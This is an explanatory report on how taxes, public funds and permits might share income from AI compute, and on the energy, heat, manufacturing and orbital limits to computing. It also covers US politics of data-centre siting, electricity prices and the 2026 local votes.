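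If computing could do all work, Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital directly. They imagine an AI system that owns all the capital and reinvests most of what it produces, while people live on the tax. A higher rate gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow. Under their simplest assumptions, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4% a year. If 100 units of capital grow to 120 before tax, a 4% tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2, so next year's revenue is 15% higher. A 50% tax takes 60 in the first year, but revenue then falls by 40% every year. If people care more about steady consumption, the best rate in one example rises to 11%.

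The 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the capital as well as to the year's growth. In the example, it takes almost a quarter of that growth.

A compute tax is a tax on one kind of capital. In their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because a compute tax would discourage companies from building data centres. They prefer to tax AI services sold to consumers, such as chatbot subscriptions, and to exempt AI that businesses use in production. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's advisory council, though the article says the company had no input.

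Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on tokens to reduce inequality only temporarily, because software's share of income falls to zero in their model. They favour taxing hardware and other physical capital. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists find that the best time to start taxing AI is when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. Progress in robotics would therefore affect when to tax AI as well as who earns the wages.

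Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, even though it would slow growth, because they think a consumption tax leaves ownership, and the power that comes with it, with the same people. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is largely about whether to equalise what people consume or what they own.

Owners could avoid a capital tax by building elsewhere. According to Trammell and Patel, an investor who sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there if returns are 5% a year, but only a year if returns are 100%. Data centres and robot factories would also no longer have to be near skilled workers. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, currently about 5% of income.

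Permits would be harder to evade than taxes. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries agree to cap the production of compute and robots. Companies bid for permits before they build, and everyone receives part of the revenue. Unlike the other remedies, this plan limits computing on purpose. Countries outside the agreement could still build as much as they liked.

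### Public funds and universal basic compute

A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares at taxpayers' expense, or the law can require companies to hand them over at the expense of existing shareholders. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes as a way of taxing companies' equity. In the economy where the owners of compute receive 80 of 100 units of income, a fund with a quarter of the shares would receive 20 and could double everyone else's income by paying it out to them.

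A company keeps its shareholders when it moves abroad, so the fund still receives dividends wherever the data centres are. Investors could still put their money into new companies that the fund has no stake in. Taking shares once wouldn't change the return on future data centres, but investors would build less if they expected the state to take more.

The fund would also have to save some of its income to keep its share of the capital. If it paid out all its income while private owners reinvested 80% of a 20% annual return, its share would fall from 25% to 7% in ten years. Individuals who spent everything their shares earned would also own a shrinking part of the capital.

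Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or give away. Trammell and Ho don't list this idea, known as universal basic compute. It would let people use machines without giving them a say in how the owners run them. If people can sell their share, it works much like a cash income that rises and falls with the price of compute.

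If all the world's AI compute were shared equally today, each person's payment would be small. The total is equivalent to 14 million H100 chips, or one for every 570 of the world's 8 billion people. If each chip ran at 10% of its peak speed on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, everyone could generate about 75,000 tokens a day. Buyers on OpenRouter have paid about $2 to $4 per million output tokens, so each person's daily share would be worth 15 to 30 cents.

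The future value of a right to compute would depend on how the law defined it. In Restrepo's model, a fixed allowance of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the lower estimate for a human brain, would be worth about as much as a wage if matching a person took that much compute. Its value, like the wage, would then stop rising. A right to a fixed percentage of all compute would grow with the economy. If the law required owners to supply the compute for free, it would act as a tax on compute and discourage them from building more. If the government bought the compute for people, taxpayers would pay, and the extra demand would encourage owners to build more.

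| Remedy | Who pays | How owners could avoid it | Effect on the amount of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Everyone who spends | Reinvesting, or spending abroad | Small if the rate is steady |
| Tax on compute or capital | Owners of capital | Building in another country | Less |
| Auctioned permits | Companies that build | Building outside the agreement | Limited by the cap |
| Fund that buys shares | Taxpayers | Refusing to sell shares in private companies | Depends on the tax that pays for it |
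| Fund or citizens who receive shares by law | Existing shareholders | Starting new companies elsewhere | Small if investors expect it only once |
| Compute that owners must supply free | Owners of compute | Supplying old chips or unpopular hours | Less |

A public fund that owns shares has an advantage when nobody knows how far AI will go. It earns ordinary returns if AI falls short of expectations, and if AI takes over most work, its income rises while revenue from wage taxes falls. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who study the US budget under several scenarios for AI, also conclude that policies that work in all of them would be especially valuable.

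These remedies would do less for people in countries with few data centres, because a government can't tax compute that is abroad. Growiec and colleagues show that when foreigners own the capital, inequality within a country may look lower only because the income has gone abroad. A country with few data centres could buy shares in foreign companies while its workers still earn enough to pay for them. Later, it would depend on other countries to share the income.

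## Physical limits on Earth and beyond it

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income vanishes only if compute keeps growing long after it has matched all human brains combined. On the middle estimate used earlier, matching 8 billion brains takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is a useful benchmark for how much computing the Earth could hold.

### Eighty terawatts

An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on 700 watts, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). A round figure for present chips is therefore 10¹² FLOP per joule, which gives

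8 × 10²⁵ / 10¹² = 8 × 10¹³ watts = 80 terawatts

The world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, including the energy that engines and power stations waste. The machines would need four times as much, which is almost 25 times the rate at which the world used electricity in 2025. Including the cooling, networking and 40% utilisation from the earlier training example would raise the total to 280 terawatts.

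Each tenfold gain in efficiency removes nine-tenths of the problem:

| FLOP per joule | Power | Compared with present energy use | Land under solar farms | Heat per square metre of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 80 terawatts | 4 times | 8 million km² | 0.16 watts |
| 10¹³ | 8 terawatts | 40% | 800,000 km² | 0.016 watts |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.8 terawatts | 4% | 80,000 km² | 0.0016 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.08 terawatts | 0.4% | 8,000 km² | 0.00016 watts |

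The land figures assume that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, that panels turn 20% of it into electricity, and that they cover a quarter of each site. A solar farm then yields 10 watts per square metre of land. Generating 80 terawatts would take an area slightly larger than Australia, about 5% of the world's land, plus enough batteries to run the machines at night. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, the same computing would need an area the size of Austria.

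Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. 80 terawatts of heat spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres comes to 0.16 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap roughly 3.5 watts per square metre, so the machines' heat would be less than a twentieth of that. This heating would also stop when the machines stopped, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

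The amount of heat added also depends on the source of the electricity. Nuclear and fossil power stations add all of their heat to the Earth. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they are darker than sand. If a desert reflects 30% of the sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, the panels absorb an extra 20% of it, which is as much energy as they deliver as electricity. On dark soil they would add very little heat.

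Waste heat would match present greenhouse warming at about 1,800 terawatts, which is 22 times the 80 terawatts, or four and a half doublings. Heat therefore becomes a serious limit soon after computing passes 80 terawatts, unless efficiency keeps improving.

### How much more efficient chips could become

The number of calculations that leading AI chips can do per joule has grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes almost nine years. The trend may not last that long, because AI chips face the same physical limits that have slowed ordinary microprocessors.

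Most of the energy in a present chip goes on moving numbers around. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists what each operation costs in CMOS, the technology of nearly all chips. The unit is the femtojoule, a millionth of a billionth of a joule:

| Operation | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| One calculation on 16-bit numbers | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
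| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so chip designers try to use each number many times before fetching the next. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a chip spends 1,000 femtojoules on each calculation. If moving data took no energy, that figure would drop to 150 femtojoules, a nearly sevenfold gain that almost reaches the second row of the table of power and land. Reaching the last two rows would require transistors that use less energy to switch, or less precise numbers with fewer bits.

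Physics sets a far lower floor. Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the same limit as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ per joule.

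To compare this with chips, we have to assume how many bits a calculation erases. If each one erases 1,000 bits, the limit is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, 350,000 times as efficient as today's chips. Machines equal to 8 billion brains would then run on 0.23 gigawatts, about as much as the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced. If each calculation erased only 100 bits, they would need a tenth of that power.

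Nobody knows how to build such a machine. The most efficient logic gates in the CMOS paper still use about 35,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit to switch, partly because random heat motion would corrupt the results if the signals were much weaker. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use even less energy. It would have to run slowly, though, and so far reversible computers exist only in small experiments.

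Better software can also reduce the power needed. Thompson and colleagues cite research finding that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect on language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. Hardware efficiency improved 45-fold in the same period. If programs could do a person's work with a hundredth of the calculations that a brain seems to perform, the power needed would fall from 80 terawatts to 0.8 with the same chips.

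The Earth could therefore support as much computing as all human brains do. If better chips and software combined made this computing a hundred times more energy-efficient, it would use a modest amount of energy, and physics allows far larger gains.

### What limits the speed

Even if there is room for so many machines, manufacturing capacity limits how quickly they could be built. Eighty billion H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would supply 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* imply that one silicon wafer yields about 67 large chips, so making the H100s would take 1.2 billion wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can process about 17 million wafers a year in all its factories, so it would need about 70 years. If each chip were 100 times as powerful, TSMC could make enough of them in less than a year.

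Copper poses a similar problem. If each megawatt of data centre contains 30 tonnes of copper, 80 terawatts of data centres would contain 2.4 billion tonnes, about a century of production at the present rate of around 23 million tonnes a year. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut this to about one year's production, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables.

Both calculations hold the number of factories and mines fixed. Some researchers argue that AI could remove this constraint by running machines that build more machines, a process they call an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide this process into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and automated factories build more of themselves without people. Finally, machines build things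 atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit such growth.

AI-focused data centres drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2025, so reaching 80 terawatts takes 12 doublings. The expansion would take 24 years if power use doubled every two years, but 12 weeks if it doubled every week.

The best-documented estimate, from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from each other, and companion tables of the equipment each industry owns. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that nobody invents anything new. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. For example, if steel were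 the only product, an industry with 100 tonnes of steel in its mills, mines and power stations could double in a year by making 100 tonnes more than it needed for repairs. With 402 industries, each must also grow fast enough to supply the others.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Today's economy, which is limited by its workforce, consumes about four-fifths of what it produces.

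The expansion would start slowly because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. If the world's electricity supply followed that schedule and each later doubling took one to two years, it would reach 80 terawatts about nine to 11 years after machines became able to do all the work.

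In Binder's fast-growing economy, most of the output is machinery, materials, energy and factories. Robots and chips together make up a small fraction, and even a tenfold rise in their cost hardly changes the growth rate. In the simplest growth model, digital workers also took only 15% of output at ordinary saving rates. Computers can therefore make all of an economy's decisions while most of its investment goes into things other than computing.

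Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is sceptical of a common argument for very fast growth, that fruit-fly populations can double in days. The fruit-fly example shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but Epoch AI calls it weak evidence about machines. It asks for engineering studies that specify a technology and work out how long a given number of AI workers would need to build it. The only public example it knows of is another study by Binder, which describes a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

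Denain and Rivière make a more immediate objection in *How fast could robot production scale up*. Even if robots became capable overnight, people would still have to manufacture the first ones, so production would take time to catch up. Denain and Rivière look at how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can provide.

Input-output tables also can't show what happens when a resource becomes harder to find. Binder acknowledges this and replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so a large rise in its costs would do little harm. That is a good answer over decades, but over a few years a shortage of a cheap input can still delay an expensive project, as is now happening with transformers for data centres, and new mines often take a decade or more to open.

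Binder thinks tasks that are hard to automate would not hold growth back for long, because workers freed from other jobs could do them. He also expects an automated economy to use up cheap oil after growing a few times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

A doubling time of one to two years therefore has some basis in data about real industries, though it assumes machines that don't exist yet. Doubling in weeks would depend on designs nobody has built.

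### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space needs no land, and its heat doesn't warm the Earth. In a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the boundary between day and night, a satellite is almost always in sunlight. Sunlight there carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a square metre of panel that converts 22% of it yields about 300 watts almost continuously. That is more than seven times the 40 watts assumed above for the same area on the ground.

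The most detailed proposal is Google's Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes satellites that carry solar panels and Google's AI chips and exchange data by light beam. Chips that work on one model have to exchange results constantly, so the satellites must fly close together, for example in a cluster of 81 within a radius of one kilometre. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) reports that Google's engineers sent 1.6 terabits a second between a pair of transceivers, but this was on a laboratory bench.

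Whether this makes economic sense depends largely on launch costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that the price of reaching low orbit could fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. They extrapolate a learning curve, on which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount launched doubles. The table below assumes that a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies and lasts five years.

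| Cost per kilowatt | Per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity on the ground, at $70 per megawatt-hour | $610 |
| Launch at $200 per kilogram | $800 |
| Launch at $2,000 per kilogram, nearer to recent prices | $8,000 |
| Computers and networking, at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices | $5,600 |

At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite would cost about as much as buying electricity on the ground, not counting the satellite itself. At $2,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost more than the computers. Even free launches would save little, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. The better argument for putting computers in orbit is that a company could get power without waiting years for a grid connection.

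Cooling is harder in space than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, at a rate of

power per square metre = εσT⁴

where ε is how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K, a flat panel loses about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides together. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, compared with 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels. The true figure would be higher, since the radiators also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. Raising the temperature to 350 K would nearly double the heat they shed, but chips tend to fail sooner when they run hot.

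The radiators are feasible, and their main drawback is their weight. The 2026 inference design tries to save weight by combining solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel. Neighbouring panels are half a metre apart, so they can exchange data at 800 gigabits a second over copper wires instead of light beams.

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can flip bits in a chip or damage it permanently. Google irradiated its chips to find out whether they could last five years in low orbit. A five-year lifespan would be acceptable, as owners on the ground might replace chips after about that long anyway. But technicians can't swap faulty parts in orbit, so operators would have to launch spares or accept a steady loss of chips.

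Companies plan to put far more computing in orbit than they have flown so far. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) reports that satellites already use AI to detect clouds, analyse their own telemetry and plan their work, all of which takes little compute. It describes Starcloud, which builds orbital computers with graphics chips, as still developing its platforms. Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each supplied 100 kilowatts, they would provide 100 gigawatts, a little less than the present capacity of all the data centres on Earth. Filing a request costs far less than building a satellite, so the request is weak evidence of how many SpaceX will build.

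Orbit may suit some kinds of computing better than others. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes one group of satellites that pass close to users and answer them directly, and another that flies in formation in dawn-dusk orbits and does the heavy computing. It treats competing with data centres on the ground as an unsolved design problem.

The speed of construction is also a tighter limit off the Earth. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, 80 terawatts of satellites would weigh 1.6 billion tonnes. Launching them would take 16 million flights at 100 tonnes each, and replacing them every five years would take almost 9,000 launches a day. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to about 90 a day. Building on this scale would probably require factories in space that use material from the Moon or asteroids. Such factories are much further from present engineering than a cluster of 81 satellites.

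### Computing on the scale of a star

The most extreme version of the idea is to turn as much matter and energy as possible into computers. The computer scientists Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli coined the term "computronium" for matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with orbiting collectors and capture most of its light. He was thinking of energy and living space, and he wanted astronomers to look for the heat that this structure, now called a Dyson sphere, would give off. In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury combined the two ideas in the Matrioshka brain, a set of Dyson spheres nested like Russian dolls. The innermost sphere powers its computing with the star's light, and each of the others uses the waste heat of the one inside it.

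The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times what people use. Under Landauer's limit, that power could erase at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at 300 K. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, gets 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ by assuming that the computer is as cold as the background radiation of space, about 2.7 K. Its writer later called the figure a lower bound because of reversible computing.

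A colder computer needs far more surface to shed the same heat. A sphere enclosing the Sun and radiating all its energy at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K, erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy, but the sphere would have to be 100 times wider, and a signal would take about two days to cross it. A computer at the same temperature as the cosmic background radiation couldn't lose any heat.

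Physics doesn't forbid computronium close to Landauer's limit or a Dyson sphere, but whether anyone could build them is an engineering conjecture. Such computronium exists only as outline designs, and a Dyson sphere would take more material than all existing industry could handle. Epoch AI describes work by Armstrong and Sandberg, who combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that humanity could start to colonise the whole reachable universe within decades. Studies like this can identify a possible route, but they don't show that it would work.

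The assumption that a civilisation would want to do this is a different kind of conjecture, because energy limits don't determine whether people or machines would prefer a star's worth of computing to leaving the planets as they are. Demand for computing might level off, as it did for lighting. Or competition between groups might push each to expand, even if their members would together have chosen not to.

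Restrepo relies on this literature when he writes that compute could reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s in the long run. He credits two works by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one from 2003 and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but shows no calculation. In the passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom imagines Dyson spheres that power computronium, first around one star and then around every star that probes could reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the book, gives the result as a total of at least 10⁸⁵ operations over the whole future. Spread over the roughly 10¹⁸ seconds for which a typical star shines, that is 10⁶⁷ operations a second.

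Reaching Restrepo's ceiling of 10⁵⁴ would take the entire output of about 7.5 million stars if each operation erased one bit at 300 K. The ceiling therefore matches neither the figure for one star nor the figure for all stars, and it is a poor guide to what an economy on Earth, or even in one solar system, could achieve.

His argument doesn't depend on it, since he only needs compute to become large enough. If people refused to let machines heat the Earth by more than greenhouse gases do now, and efficiency stopped improving at 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, the 1,800 terawatts allowed would still run 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. That is more than 2,000 times the estimate for all human brains, and it would cap labour's share of income at about 0.04%.

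## Who decides where chips, power and capital go

People decide how much computing to build, and where, long before computing reaches any physical limit. In the United States, a company that wants a large data centre needs customers, chips, loans, a site, permits and a grid connection. Different organisations control these, and most can delay or stop the project.

### One data centre, from plan to operation

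Suppose a hyperscaler plans a 500-megawatt campus in Texas and expects to rent most of it to an AI developer. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gives, the campus would cost about $20 billion, including $14 billion for computers and networking.

The AI developer can end the project by refusing to sign a lease, because few lenders would finance a building without a tenant. The hyperscaler could still go ahead with its own money, and use the chips itself or find another tenant. Companies can even rent chips to their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two main data centres, and part of the other, for up to $15 billion a year.

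Chip designers such as Nvidia choose whose orders to fill first when chips are scarce, and the manufacturer TSMC decides how fast to expand its factories. But Nvidia depends on its largest buyers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep them supplied, and they have much more influence than a small cloud company does.

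Lenders can refuse to finance construction, or they can attach conditions to their loans. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises them to release money only as a project reaches set milestones, and to secure the right to take over its contracts if the developer fails. When funding depends on milestones, a long wait for a permit can cut off the money even if no official rejects the project.

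In Texas, the city or county usually decides whether the land may hold a data centre, and the state's environmental agency issues permits. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, checks whether the lines can carry the load, and must approve even a finished campus before it can draw power. The federal government taxes data centres' owners, sets tariffs on imported equipment and decides which chips may leave the country, but it doesn't approve most data centres individually.

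### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about a quarter, Meta's at about a tenth, and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. These figures are approximate because they miss some owners and compare chips by their peak speed.

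The companies that develop the best-known models use much less than this, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
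| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used an estimated 20–30% of working compute. This share is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Epoch AI's assumptions give a working stock equivalent to 12–16 million H100s. All five developers together used about 40–50% of it. Much of the rest ran social media recommendation systems, served ordinary cloud customers or ran models from smaller developers.

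Use of AI compute could soon become more concentrated. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple the amount they use every year while the world total triples. They would then use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI notes that after that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Spending is concentrated in American companies as well. Epoch AI expects the world's AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The five hyperscalers' projected spending of more than $800 billion would be about four-fifths of that, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI. A smaller share goes into sites in the United States. Furman's estimate of above-trend US investment is roughly $440 billion a year and Goldman Sachs's forecast is roughly $600 billion, or about half of the world total. The US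 government therefore has legal authority over the companies that do most of the spending, and state and local governments control the sites that receive about half of it.

### How electricity is rationed and paid for

Developers that want grid power have to join a queue, but they often request connections in several places and build in only one, so the queue is a poor guide to what will be built. By August 2026, companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests were for data centres.

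ERCOT has begun to separate serious projects from speculative ones. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT placed 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier of its first group study and 158 projects, totalling 128 gigawatts, in a second tier. It left another 302 gigawatts out of the study. Deposits also discourage speculation. Under draft rules for large users, a company that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining deposit, and the rest would benefit other customers.

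A utility also has to protect itself against customers who ask for more power than they use. If it builds lines for a 100-megawatt data centre that draws only 40 megawatts, other customers may have to pay for the unused part. Many utilities therefore have special tariffs for large loads. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved one for AEP Ohio that makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections in AEP Ohio's area then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Texas regulators are considering a standard contract that would set a similar minimum charge and make large customers pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them.

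These charges don't cover every cost. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C., holds capacity auctions, in which the owners of power stations promise to be available in a future year. Everyone in the region pays for the result. The last column of this table multiplies the auction price by 2 kilowatts, a plausible figure for what a household needs at the busiest hour:

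| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost for the household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $1.80 |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $16 |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $20 |
| 2027–28 | $333 | $20 |

PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of the last three auctions, to data centres that were already running or that PJM expected. Closures of old power stations and stricter rules for counting capacity also raised prices. Prices in the last two auctions would have been higher without a cap that PJM adopted after Pennsylvania's governor complained.

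A developer that builds power plants on site can avoid the queue, but it must buy scarce turbines and spare capacity. It can also avoid the regulator in some cases. The 2026 pause on grid approvals in Texas exempted projects that supplied all their own power, as well as those in parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid.

### Whether households pay more

A data centre can push household bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and power stations and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover these fixed costs. A data centre then buys another terawatt-hour. If the existing equipment can serve it, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 11 terawatt-hours and the charge falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year to serve it, the charge rises to 10.9 cents.

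Evidence from before 2025 mostly fits the first case. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the US states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Part of this may be because data centres seek out states with cheap power. The result is also an average over homes and businesses, and many grids had spare capacity in those years.

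Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission concluded in 2024 that they were then paying their full share of costs, but that building new power stations and lines for them could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. The PJM auctions suggest that region has already run out of spare capacity. Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices eventually rose near data centres.

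Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which monthly wholesale power prices in some areas rose by as much as 267% between 2020 and 2025. This is the most alarming figure, but it needs more caution because wholesale prices make up only part of a bill and electricity was unusually cheap during the pandemic.

Bills have also risen because of grid modernisation and protection against storms and wildfires, according to the Associated Press in *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). A household that blames a new data centre for its higher bill may therefore be partly wrong. But the evidence since 2025 supports the complaint better than the older studies do, at least in regions where supply can't keep up with demand.

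### Pauses, bans and the November vote

State legislators introduced more than 190 bills on data centres in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), values the projects those governments had blocked or delayed at $64 billion. Furman's above-trend estimate implies US investment in AI of $440 billion a year, so the value of these projects equals less than two months of that investment.

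New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in July 2026. For up to a year, the state will not issue new environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the order, describes a planned fund that would make developers pay in advance for grid improvements and support new clean power. The order stopped relatively little construction because New York had not attracted the largest data centres, as the Associated Press noted in *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

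Texas mattered much more. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had spent years attracting data centres, but on 3 August he ordered regulators to audit every project waiting for a grid connection and to approve none until they had finished. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, and power and water use. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the regulator had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their power and water use, and only 28 had answered. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits.

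On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than 1,000 residents. Other trackers give slightly different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with more than three-quarters of the vote.

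Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the successful measures by describing them all as bans or halts. Many only capped a project's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. Capital B also cites an opposition group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the industry's spending gained it very little in these contests.

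Opponents had often organised before a measure reached the ballot, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Opponents' 40 wins out of 41 therefore overstate opposition nationwide. Polls still show that a clear majority opposes building data centres locally. Gallup found in the spring that about seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community.

It is harder to tell how much data centres affected the races for governor and Congress, where Democrats won control of both houses. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a Wisconsin poll that compared issues.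 High electricity bills also link data centres to the cost of living, so voters may not have separated the two.

### What changed after the election

Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Of the 34 winners in governors' races called by early November, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Ohio's governor appoints the state's utility commission, which could affect projects long after the campaign. OpenAI responded two days after the vote with new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

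In Texas, the first change after the election made building easier. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals, so many projects could get permission to build but not to connect to the grid. The regulators expected two reports by 10 December and planned to discuss them a week later.

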